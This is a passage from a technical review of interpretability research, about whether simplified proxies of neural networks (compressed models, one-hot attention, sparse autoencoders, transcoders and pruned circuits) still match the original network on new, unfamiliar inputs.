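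Wang and Bagci (2026) tested this idea in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, using eight language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They damaged the models in four random ways, such as adding noise to the weights or removing layers, and compressed them by three standard methods. Then they recorded the order in which 16 short-answer tasks failed as the damage increased. Within a model, the orders under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90. The correlation between the orders under compression and random damage was 0.875, even though the compression methods choose what to remove by its effect on sample text.

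Tasks with small answer margins failed first. Wang and Bagci define the margin as the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and the best wrong candidate. Their explanation is similar to the score condition, in that a model keeps giving the correct answer as long as the margin is larger than the disturbance. In six of seven models, a task's average margin predicted its fragility better than the undamaged model's accuracy.

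For single facts, the margin was a poor predictor of survival under compression, with a correlation of only about 0.1. Survival under random damage was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71. Compression can disturb two facts with equal margins very differently, so predicting a proxy's failures requires knowing its error as well as the original's margin.

Rare answers also disappeared early. Among the capital cities that an undamaged model knew, the first lost were those that seldom appear with their country in a large collection of text. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, had found almost the opposite. Across 11 compression methods, models kept a smaller share of their accuracy on well-known subjects than on obscure ones.

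Wang and Bagci attribute the disagreement to two choices in the earlier experiment. It grouped questions by the popularity of the subject, for example the country, but in Wang and Bagci's data only the frequency of the answer had an independent effect. It also included questions that the original model answered incorrectly. The second problem also applies to proxies, because a proxy can't lose a correct answer that the original never gave.

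If the order of failure depends mainly on the model, two proxies built in different ways may fail on the same inputs, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right. But the shared order did not hold for longer tasks such as writing code, and one compression method produced different orders in different models. The bracket experiment is another exception, because the one-hot proxy remained faithful on structures where the low-rank and clustered proxies failed.

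### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations can all be partly true, and they overlap, because weak features matter most when leads are small. But they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What changes on the new data | Fitting again on new data, with equally many directions | Familiar inputs with small leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing directions | Dropped parts grow | Closes most of the gap | The proxy is mostly faithful |
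| Weak features | Strong features tie more often | Helps little, unless the weak features have grown stronger | The proxy often fails |
| Fragile inputs | Leads shrink | Helps little | Almost any simplification often fails |

The most direct experiment is to split the new data in two, refit the directions on one half, and test the proxy on the other. The number of directions must stay the same, because adding more would help under any of the explanations. If agreement with the original rises to its level on familiar data, the old directions were the problem. If it hardly rises, researchers can use the familiar data to choose the same number of directions by their effect on predictions instead of their variance. An improvement on the new data would then point to weak features. To test for general fragility, they could check whether the proxy fails on the same inputs as one that randomly disturbs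 the scores by a similar amount.

An easier test uses the existing proxy. Anyone who can run both the original and the proxy can calculate the leads and errors, then compare familiar and new inputs on which the original has equal leads. If the proxy agrees with the original equally often on both, its lower overall agreement on new data comes from smaller leads. If it still does worse on the new inputs, its errors there must be larger or less likely to cancel.

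The cause so far seems to differ from case to case. Missing directions explain most of the change from literature to code in Zhang's experiment, while the failures on new bracket strings seem to come from weak features or small leads.

### Why one-hot attention can be too accurate

The one-hot proxy computes the original scores exactly, so it never changes which key ranks first, and the condition about $2\varepsilon$ doesn't apply to it. Its error comes from the attention that the original gives to all the other positions. If position $j$ ranks first, the proxy's output differs from the original's by

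$$W_O \sum_{m \ne j} A_{im}\,(v_j - v_m)$$

This is small if the other positions have little weight in total, or if they supply nearly the same value.

That total weight depends on how many positions there are. If the top position leads each of the $n - 1$ others by $\Delta$, its weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a lead of 6, the original gives the position a weight of about 0.93 among 32 positions but only 0.44 among 512, while the one-hot proxy gives it a weight of 1 in both cases. To keep a weight of 0.93 among 512 positions, the original would need a lead of 8.8. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the required lead grows with the logarithm of the length.

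Training can't prevent this dilution indefinitely. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* proves that in a standard transformer with a fixed vocabulary, every attention weight must approach zero as the number of positions grows, because the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores can't exceed a fixed limit. The paper also measures this gap in Gemma 2B, a small language model, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average gap was 5.7. A head with that gap could give one position only about 7% of its attention, even if every other position had the lowest score, and a one-hot proxy would discard the other 93%. The widest gap was 14.8, enough for a head to give one position over 99%, so researchers should check each head before they treat its attention as one-hot.

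In ordinary text, some competing tokens score much closer to the highest score than others. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that how much sharpening an attention head needs depends on how many competitors are within each distance of the highest score. This is consistent with the results for the bracket models, which handled a change in length alone but did worse at new depths, where their queries and keys were closer together.

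One-hot attention removes dilution but not errors in the scores. *Softmax is not Enough* describes a single head trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% on sets of 16 to 22.6% on sets of 4,096, partly because a wrong item sometimes had the highest score. *Attention at Absolute Zero* reports that networks whose usual attention was replaced with one-hot attention were right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096, since small errors in the scores were enough to change which item scored highest.

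One-hot attention can also make a model worse. If a position with the wrong value gets 40% of the attention and two positions with the right value get 30% each, the original may well answer correctly, but the one-hot proxy will use only the wrong value. The slight improvement in the bracket experiment therefore doesn't mean that one-hot attention improves models in general.

Some newer designs reduce dilution. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find information among very many documents to dilution, and tests several remedies. One of them, which *TabICLv2* (2026) also describes, multiplies the scores by $s \log n$, where $s$ is an adjustable number. The combined weight of rivals with equal scores, relative to the top position, is then about $n^{1 - s\Delta}$. If $s\Delta$ is greater than 1, this ratio falls as the input gets longer, so a one-hot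 proxy should become more faithful instead of less.

### Don't simpler models generalize better?

A model with many adjustable numbers can fit accidents in its training examples, while a simple one usually fits well only if it has captured a real pattern. It is therefore natural to expect a simplified model to do at least as well as the original on new data. Statisticians can make the idea precise. Suppose we choose among $N$ candidate models using $n$ random examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every candidate's error rate on the examples differs from its error rate on new data by at most

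$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The fewer candidates there are, the smaller this difference.

But the result applies only to new data from the same distribution as the examples, so it gives no assurance about deeper nesting or another programming language. It also limits only the difference between two error rates, and a very simple model can have a high error rate on both kinds of data. The low-rank bracket proxy seems to be such a model. It looked excellent on seen structures because these were short strings, which are not a random sample of the training data. Its problem is underfitting, whereas the classical argument for simplicity is a warning about overfitting. (Proxies with many trained numbers, such as the transcoders in the next section, can also overfit by memorising examples.)

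The low-rank proxy also may not be simpler in the relevant sense. Its queries and keys have fewer dimensions, but the rule "attend to the latest unmatched opening bracket" is shorter than any accurate description of a head that follows it in some strings and confuses depths two levels apart in others. When a network needs many directions to follow a simple rule, removing some can leave it with a more complicated one.

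Finally, the classical argument is about getting the right answers, while a faithful proxy has to match the original network, including its mistakes. When a simpler version generalizes better than the network, as Omlin and Giles's smallest automata and the one-hot proxy did, that makes it a less faithful guide to the network.

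## Do sparse autoencoders and transcoders have the same problem?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which have largely replaced principal components, can also produce proxies that match a network on familiar data but compute its outputs differently. Experiments on small networks whose computation is known show this directly. The evidence for real language models is less direct, because nobody knows their full computation and most tests of the proxies use familiar text.

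### How the sparse methods work

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give formulas for the standard version that amount to

$$a = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat x = D a + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $a$ are called features, and each column of $D$ is one feature's direction. There are usually more features than entries in $x$, but training keeps most of them at zero by minimising

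$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation, and the second is a sparsity penalty. Another common version has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest features. To name a feature, researchers look for a pattern, such as mentions of living rooms, in the texts that activate it most strongly.

A transcoder has the same structure, but it receives the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so the first term becomes $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat y \rVert^2$. Researchers adopted transcoders in 2024 because they make circuits easier to trace. With an autoencoder on each side of an MLP, we can see which features go in and which come out, but the neurons in between combine them in complicated ways. A transcoder replaces those neurons with features, each of which adds a fixed direction to the residual stream in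 proportion to its activity.

Features in successive layers are often near-duplicates, which makes the traced circuits long and repetitive. A cross-layer transcoder addresses this by letting a feature that reads from one layer write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Its prediction for layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

$$\hat y^{(\ell)} = \sum_{m \le \ell} D^{(m \to \ell)} a^{(m)}$$

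Replacing a language model's MLPs with transcoders of either kind produces a replacement model. Researchers trace circuits in the replacement model and then attribute those circuits to the original.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that the field underestimated how much changed when it moved from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes a vector that the original model has already computed. If the description is accurate, poorly chosen features can make the model harder to understand, but they will not misstate what the vector contains. A transcoder performs part of the model's computation itself, and may use a method that gives the right answers only on data like its training set.

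A per-layer transcoder can stray only so far, because it replaces a single step and has to match the model's state after that step. This is like requiring two sorting programs to have the same list after every pass. But a transcoder can go wrong even within one step, as Olah's toy model shows.

### A transcoder that memorizes

The original network in this toy model computes the absolute value of each input coordinate:

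$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the basic training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs finds the correct solution, with one feature for the positive side of each coordinate and one for the negative side.

Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, recur throughout the training data. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that responds to $p$ as a whole and produces the whole answer at once:

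$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

(Here $\lambda$ is a learned scale, not the penalty weight as before.) Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original network treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder has memorized a datapoint that the original has not.

The sparsity penalty favors memorizing $p$ because the correct solution uses three active features for $p$, while a datapoint feature can replace them with one. Memorizing $p$ would have no advantage without the penalty and would rarely help if $p$ were not repeated. When Olah varied the penalty and the repetition, the amount of memorization depended on their product. The ordinary features for the first three coordinates also shifted so that they stayed inactive on $p$.

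Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$, and no other feature is active near $p$. At $p$, the datapoint feature has the value 3 − 2 = 1, and the transcoder correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three coordinates. If the first coordinate drops to 0.9, the original outputs (0.9, 1, 1). The feature's value also drops to 0.9, so the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Because the transcoder has zero error on the repeated input $p$, a researcher who looked only at the average error on the training data would hardly notice the flaw.

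Text collections also contain repeated passages, and language models memorize some of them. A transcoder of such a model should have datapoint features for those passages. So when researchers find a datapoint feature, they have to work out whether the model memorized the text or only the transcoder did.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

In this example the transcoder has the right output at $p$ but responds wrongly to small changes. The Jacobian records these responses. It is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the two Jacobians are

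$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the original, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each depends on all three.

Olah proposes penalizing the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices, which is 6 here, during training. Computing a full Jacobian for every input would take a lot of compute, so the method multiplies both matrices by a random vector and compares the results. The average over many random vectors equals the original penalty up to a constant factor. In the toy model, the penalty eliminated the datapoint feature, but the features for the three repeated coordinates remained slightly distorted.

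Olah presents this as a preliminary result and notes that the transcoder can get around the sparsity penalty by giving a feature very large weights and a very negative bias. The feature is then barely active, so it adds little to the penalty, but its steep slope can make the Jacobians match. A penalty that comes closer to counting active features makes this harder.

The other limit is that a perfect match may be undesirable. Language models probably represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several features. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for other things the neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched all ten singular values would reproduce side effects of this sharing.

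The method also compares slopes only at the training inputs. Two functions can have the same values and slopes throughout one region but differ outside it.

### A transcoder that skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to depart from the original, because one feature can write to many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests the consequences on a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is. The first layer compares the inputs in each pair:

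$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are both 1 and the output is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and the output is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs, with enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, in which four features each recognised one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly. The original network computes the expression in two steps, and cutting the connection between its layers destroys its ability to do so. Anyone who traced the transcoder's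 circuit would conclude that the network finds the answer in one step. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network recovered both steps.

Because the transcoder was right on all 16 inputs, the experiment doesn't show how such a shortcut would behave on new ones. The following shortcut, built by hand for illustration and different from the one the transcoder learned, does:

$$s = \sum_{\pm,\,\pm} \text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3\big)$$

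The sum runs over the four choices of signs. This formula gives the same output as the original for every combination of inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. For example, with a = 0.9, b = −0.9, c = 0.8 and d = −0.8, both give 0.4. But at a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0. In the original, a large enough difference between a and b can make up for the lack of any difference between c and d, but two inputs between −1 and 1 never differ by that much.

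A researcher could test millions of inputs in the familiar range without finding an error. Comparing the slopes of the final output would not help either, because functions that agree throughout a region also have the same slopes there, except at isolated kinks. An intervention would reveal the shortcut even on familiar data. When both pairs differ, setting e and f to zero changes the original's output from 1 to 0, but the shortcut has no e or f to change.

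### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps in real models?

The researchers argue that ordinary training rewards such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty depends mostly on how many features are active, and it increases little when an active feature writes to additional layers. A common version of the penalty uses the length of all the feature's output vectors concatenated into one. Four vectors of length 1 form a concatenated vector of length 2, while the lengths for four separate features with one such vector each would add up to 4.

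If this is right, cross-layer transcoders of real models should rely heavily on early layers. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small with otherwise matching methods. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they traced which features supported the most probable next token. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the support came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders it grew steadily from layer to layer.

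Both results fit the argument, but neither proves that the transcoders skipped real steps. A cross-layer transcoder is meant to represent a repeated feature once, at the layer where it first appears, so even a faithful one would probably rely more on early layers. The two sets of Gemma transcoders also came from different developers, and their training may have differed in other ways.

The researchers found a more specific disagreement between the per-layer and cross-layer transcoders in Gemma 2's continuation of the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs that helped to predict "sell". These features became active as expected on 11 of 20 prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, all written by a language model. Suppressing the features changed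 the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no corresponding features, and its circuit suggested that the model had memorized the text. The suppression results are a reason to prefer the verb-list explanation, but the researchers accept that the per-layer transcoders might show structure that isn't in the model.

Readers of an early write-up raised several objections. One wanted to see inputs on which the toy transcoder and the network give different outputs, since unfaithful circuits matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new data. This reader suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. It is a sensible test, but as the hand-built shortcut demonstrates, it can fail to reveal a difference unless the inputs also leave the familiar range. (The researchers replied that two different mechanisms could agree even on all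 new inputs.)

Another reader thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers answered that the penalty makes such omissions systematic, and they proposed penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to. A third reader had tried something similar on the Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. This informal result casts some doubt on the remedy and perhaps on the explanation behind it.

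### Do features keep their meaning on new data?

The names that researchers give to sparse autoencoder features can be wrong about new data, even though the autoencoders don't replace any of the model's computation. Zhang and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. A ReLU feature is active for every vector on one side of a flat boundary, however far away it is. The boundary may perfectly separate a concept from everything else in the data studied, but the active side also includes large regions where there were no data.

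*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested how well features identify concepts after the data shifts. The study trained two kinds of probe on activations from Gemma 2 9B. One used a small set of autoencoder features, and the other applied ordinary logistic regression to the raw activations. Each probe was scored by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

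In tests on eight datasets that differed from the training data, the probes on sparse autoencoder features often generalized worse than plain logistic regression. Two of the datasets contained harder tests of grammar and logical entailment, three had text in another language, and three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters. Each dataset had 300 test examples.

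In one of these tests, the probes had to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. The feature was inactive on the French phrase, although its automatically generated description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", did not indicate that it was limited to English. Removing features that seemed irrelevant to the task improved the AUC slightly on two of three datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, so irrelevant features explain only a small part of the decline.

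Plain probes can also fail on new kinds of data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. They chose features using 2,000 questions about short passages, then tested those features on other kinds of question. In one set, the model had to complete equations, some of which had variables with no given value. In another, it had to know the ages of people, only some of whom were famous.

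On the original kind of question, the best features were about 80% accurate and a plain probe about 90%. Neither was reliable on other kinds. Some features matched the plain probe on another set of passage questions, and some did fairly well on questions about celebrities, where the plain probe did badly. But the features did poorly on yes-or-no questions. The autoencoder contained good features for several of the new datasets, but these were not the ones selected on the original questions. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual way of choosing features can fail even when suitable ones exist.

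Familiar concepts can also appear in new combinations, which tests systematic generalization. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations, each mixing a few active concepts into a vector with fewer entries than there were concepts in total. In the simplest case, concept 1 appeared with concept 2 during training, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concept 1 never appeared with concept 3. A probe for concept 1 could therefore rely partly on signs of concept 2, and would then fail when concept 1 appeared with concept 3.

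Autoencoder features and plain probes both did much worse on the withheld combinations. But the information was still there. A slower method that solves a separate optimisation problem for each input was about 97% accurate when given the true concept directions, even with 10,000 concepts. It gained little when given the directions an autoencoder had learned. The main problem was therefore that the autoencoders had learned the wrong directions, and more training data did not fix this.

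An older, slow algorithm learned better directions when there were no more than 500 concepts. Using these directions, it reached 92% on the new combinations, compared with 83% for a plain probe, but with thousands of concepts it failed too. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried it on two real language models, where it did slightly better than autoencoders. Those tests used familiar data, because no public dataset of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts.

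### A failing probe and a failing replacement

These experiments never compare a replacement model's outputs with the original's, so they do not show that the two would diverge. The plain probes read the original model's own activations, with no proxy involved, and still fail on some new data.

The "living room" feature might describe the model accurately. If the model represents the English and French phrases separately, an autoencoder should give them separate features, and a replacement built from those features could predict French text well. The mistake would be naming the feature as if it represented the general concept. Conversely, the toy cross-layer transcoder's features would be perfect probes for whether the expression is true, but its circuit leaves out half of the network's algorithm.

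### Three ways to run a replacement

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) directly tested transcoders as replacements for MLPs in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using three tests. In the clean-input test, every transcoder receives the input the original model would have supplied at that layer. In the error-propagating test, each transcoder receives the output of the layers before it, including the errors of earlier transcoders. The single-layer test replaces only one MLP at a time.

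If every transcoder did exactly what its MLP does, there would be no errors to pass on and the three tests would give the same result. The researchers trained separate transcoders for each of these conditions to preserve the model's final predictions. They then measured how much the replacements increased the model's loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. The original model's loss was 2.71.

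| Per-layer transcoders trained with | Increase in loss when tested the same way | Increase in loss when tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Errors from earlier layers | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean inputs) |
| One layer replaced at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four replaced) |

A loss increase of 0.18 raises perplexity by about 20%, while an increase of 2.9 multiplies it by 18. Cross-layer transcoders were similarly sensitive. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained with errors had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes as well as to imitate the MLPs. The replacements produced unfamiliar activations on familiar text, as Salfati's linear maps did. The matching test alone would not have revealed the problem.

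Agreement between the three tests is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because all three use familiar text.

### Splitting up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues' alternative keeps the original network's structure and splits its weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices plus a small remainder:

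$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A second network predicts which of these parts the model needs at each position in a text. On average, the model needed 205 of about 10,000. During training, the researchers removed the other parts, wholly or partly, in many combinations, some random and some chosen by an algorithm to do as much damage as possible. The goal was for the model's predictions to stay the same in every case.

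They explain this strict requirement with a deliberately bad decomposition. Suppose we invent a separate part for each training example, and each part produces the right output for its example and is otherwise switched off. These parts would reproduce the training data perfectly, but they would reveal nothing about the model and would be useless on new inputs. Such a lookup table passes a test in which we remove all the unneeded parts together, but fails when we leave some of them switched on, because those parts interfere with the output.

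Transcoders have no comparable safeguard against Olah's datapoint features. When given a longer list of features, transcoders used nearly all of them, often by splitting a broad feature into several narrow ones. The decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts even when its capacity grew eightfold.

In all three replacement tests, the decomposition increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42. The increases were similar partly because the decomposition was trained with many kinds of partial removal. But the best transcoders increased the loss less than the decomposition did in the test that matched the transcoders' training. With only the needed parts of the decomposition switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after a tenth of its training.

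The decomposition also isn't fully robust. When the algorithm spent 20 steps searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unneeded parts, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original's predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps, it was 40.2. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough, and they haven't yet applied the method to larger language models.

### Are neurons a better proxy?

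The simplest alternative to a transcoder is the MLP itself with most of its neurons switched off. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons for each token, typically about 50, and trained a linear correction to their combined output. In Gemma 3 4B, this sparsified MLP reproduced the original MLP's output much less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the model's final predictions closer to those of the original model. Transcoders apparently use much of their capacity to reproduce details that hardly affect predictions, at least on the text tested.

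Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many features were close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of most models, these neuron features accounted for about half of all feature activity or more. They then compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's to find out which features reflect the MLP's own computation. A score of 1 means the matrices are identical up to scale, and 0 means they are unrelated. In one later layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, while all the other features together scored 0.05.

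When the same transcoder was trained again from a different random start, many of the neuron features recurred, but most of the other features did not. In a transcoder with about a million features, only 22,000 recurred, close to the number of neurons in the layer if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. In two cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. The researchers regard this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, which fits the skipped step in the XOR network.

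Transcoders can still be useful despite these results. A score of 0.3 is hard to judge in isolation, since Olah gives reasons not to expect a perfect match. Transcoders also represent specific concepts better than neurons do. For 75.6% of the common two-word phrases tested, the transcoder feature that best detected the phrase was also activated most strongly by it. With neurons, this was true for almost none of the phrases.

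A sparsified MLP is also a proxy, and the small activations it discards may matter more on new text, as the weak directions probably did in the bracket experiment. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians only at ordinary inputs and did not test how the sparsified model responds to interventions.

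## Do circuits found by pruning behave like the full model on new inputs?

Circuits found by pruning often behave differently from the full model on new inputs. A small circuit can do well on familiar inputs but follow a different rule from the full model on new ones. Some circuits are exceptions, including one that correctly predicted how the full model would fail on unusual inputs.

A circuit becomes a proxy when researchers run it with the rest of the network switched off. Unlike a transcoder, it consists entirely of the model's own parts, but it can still misrepresent the model. Without the other parts, the remaining ones receive different inputs and may do something they never did in the full model.

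### How researchers extract and score a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers start with a task and a set of prompts for it. A standard task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". The researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, or smaller units, and whose edges carry one node's output to another's input. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) explains that most methods estimate how much ablating each edge changes the output and average this over the prompts. They then keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves enough of the behaviour, usually at least 80%.

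Researchers have to replace each signal they remove. They may use zero, the signal's average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt, such as a sentence with three different names. None of these replacements is neutral. For example, zero may be unlike anything the remaining parts normally receive, and a value from another prompt may conflict with the current prompt.

A common score for the result is

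$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers, before it converts them to probabilities. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. If $m$ is 4, 3.5 and −1 for these, the circuit's faithfulness is 4.5/5, or 0.9. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit's average difference is larger than the full model's. Because $m$ is an average, a circuit can also score 1 when its differences are too large on some prompts and too small on others.

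Other methods learn an on-off switch for every component and adjust the switches until a few components do the task well. The search space is very large, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten nodes out of a thousand. Some of these choices may give the right answers in ways unrelated to how the full network finds them.

### Equal scores, different generalization

*The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) showed that this freedom matters. The study used BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do fairly well at this by checking whether the sentences share many words, but this shortcut fails on harder test sentences. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor", even though both contain the same words.

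In one study, researchers pruned the same trained model 12 times from different random starts, each time removing half of its attention heads and MLPs. All the pruned networks came within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary examples. On one type of hard example, in which the first sentence only states a condition ("If the artist slept, the actor ran"), their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33% for the full model. The ranking of the pruned networks also depended on the type of example. The network that scored 50.2% on conditional examples scored 19.5% on examples with subject and object swapped, while another scored 18.0% on the conditional examples and 41.4% on the swapped ones.

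With 70% of their components removed, the networks still scored 74% to 76% on ordinary sentences but failed on almost every type of hard sentence. All the pruned networks shared nine attention heads, four of which attended to words that occur in both sentences. The full model also needs some of these nine heads for hard cases, since removing three of them cut its accuracy on swapped sentences from 86.7% to 3.6%. The heads that correct the shortcut apparently need its output. A search that uses only ordinary sentences can remove the correcting heads with little loss of accuracy, because the shortcut is nearly sufficient for those sentences.

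### A circuit that predicted new failures

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, to make circuits easier to find. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few enough connections for a researcher to follow by hand.

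The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they used learned switches to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer. They replaced the deleted activations with their averages over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

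One circuit, with seven nodes and four edges, determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, much like the first head of the bracket model in section 4. A later head responds only if the average is high enough, and then the model closes two brackets.

This explanation implies two mistakes. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list should raise the average and make the model close two brackets instead of one. A very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close one instead of two. Gao and colleagues tested both cases on new inputs, and the model made both mistakes. The dilution mistake occurred in the full, unpruned model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

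This is strong evidence that a circuit can reveal how a model behaves outside the data used to find it, though the case is a favourable one. The researchers examined only three tasks closely, chose circuits that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They checked their descriptions by intervening on individual nodes and removed unnecessary nodes by hand. They warn that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

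### What a replication found

In a later replication, a researcher trained similar models on simple English stories and confirmed the main result on two of three tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model when choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and when choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names. When choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, and the researcher then checked whether they described what the models were doing.

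The clearest test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", to match the first name. In every sentence used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender.

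The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender sentences and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first name. The researcher pruned it 100 times, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the required loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences, so they followed the wrong rule even though the full model did not. Other runs with the same settings produced circuits that generalized.

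Both rules give the same answers on the opposite-gender sentences, so testing more of them could not have exposed the mistake. For the same reason, pruning the circuit to match the model's predictions instead of the correct answers would not have helped much.

Another experiment used a task the model had no reason to perform. The researcher changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The nonsense task was harder than the ordinary one, which needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 is still very few. A small circuit that performs well is therefore weak evidence that the full model performs the same computation.

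Some heads and nodes also played different roles in the circuit than in the full model. In one full model, a head attended strongly from the last word to the name, but in the pronoun circuit it attended equally to every word. This still worked because the only value signals left were strong on names and weak everywhere else. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence did not distinguish them.

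### Why pruning can cheat

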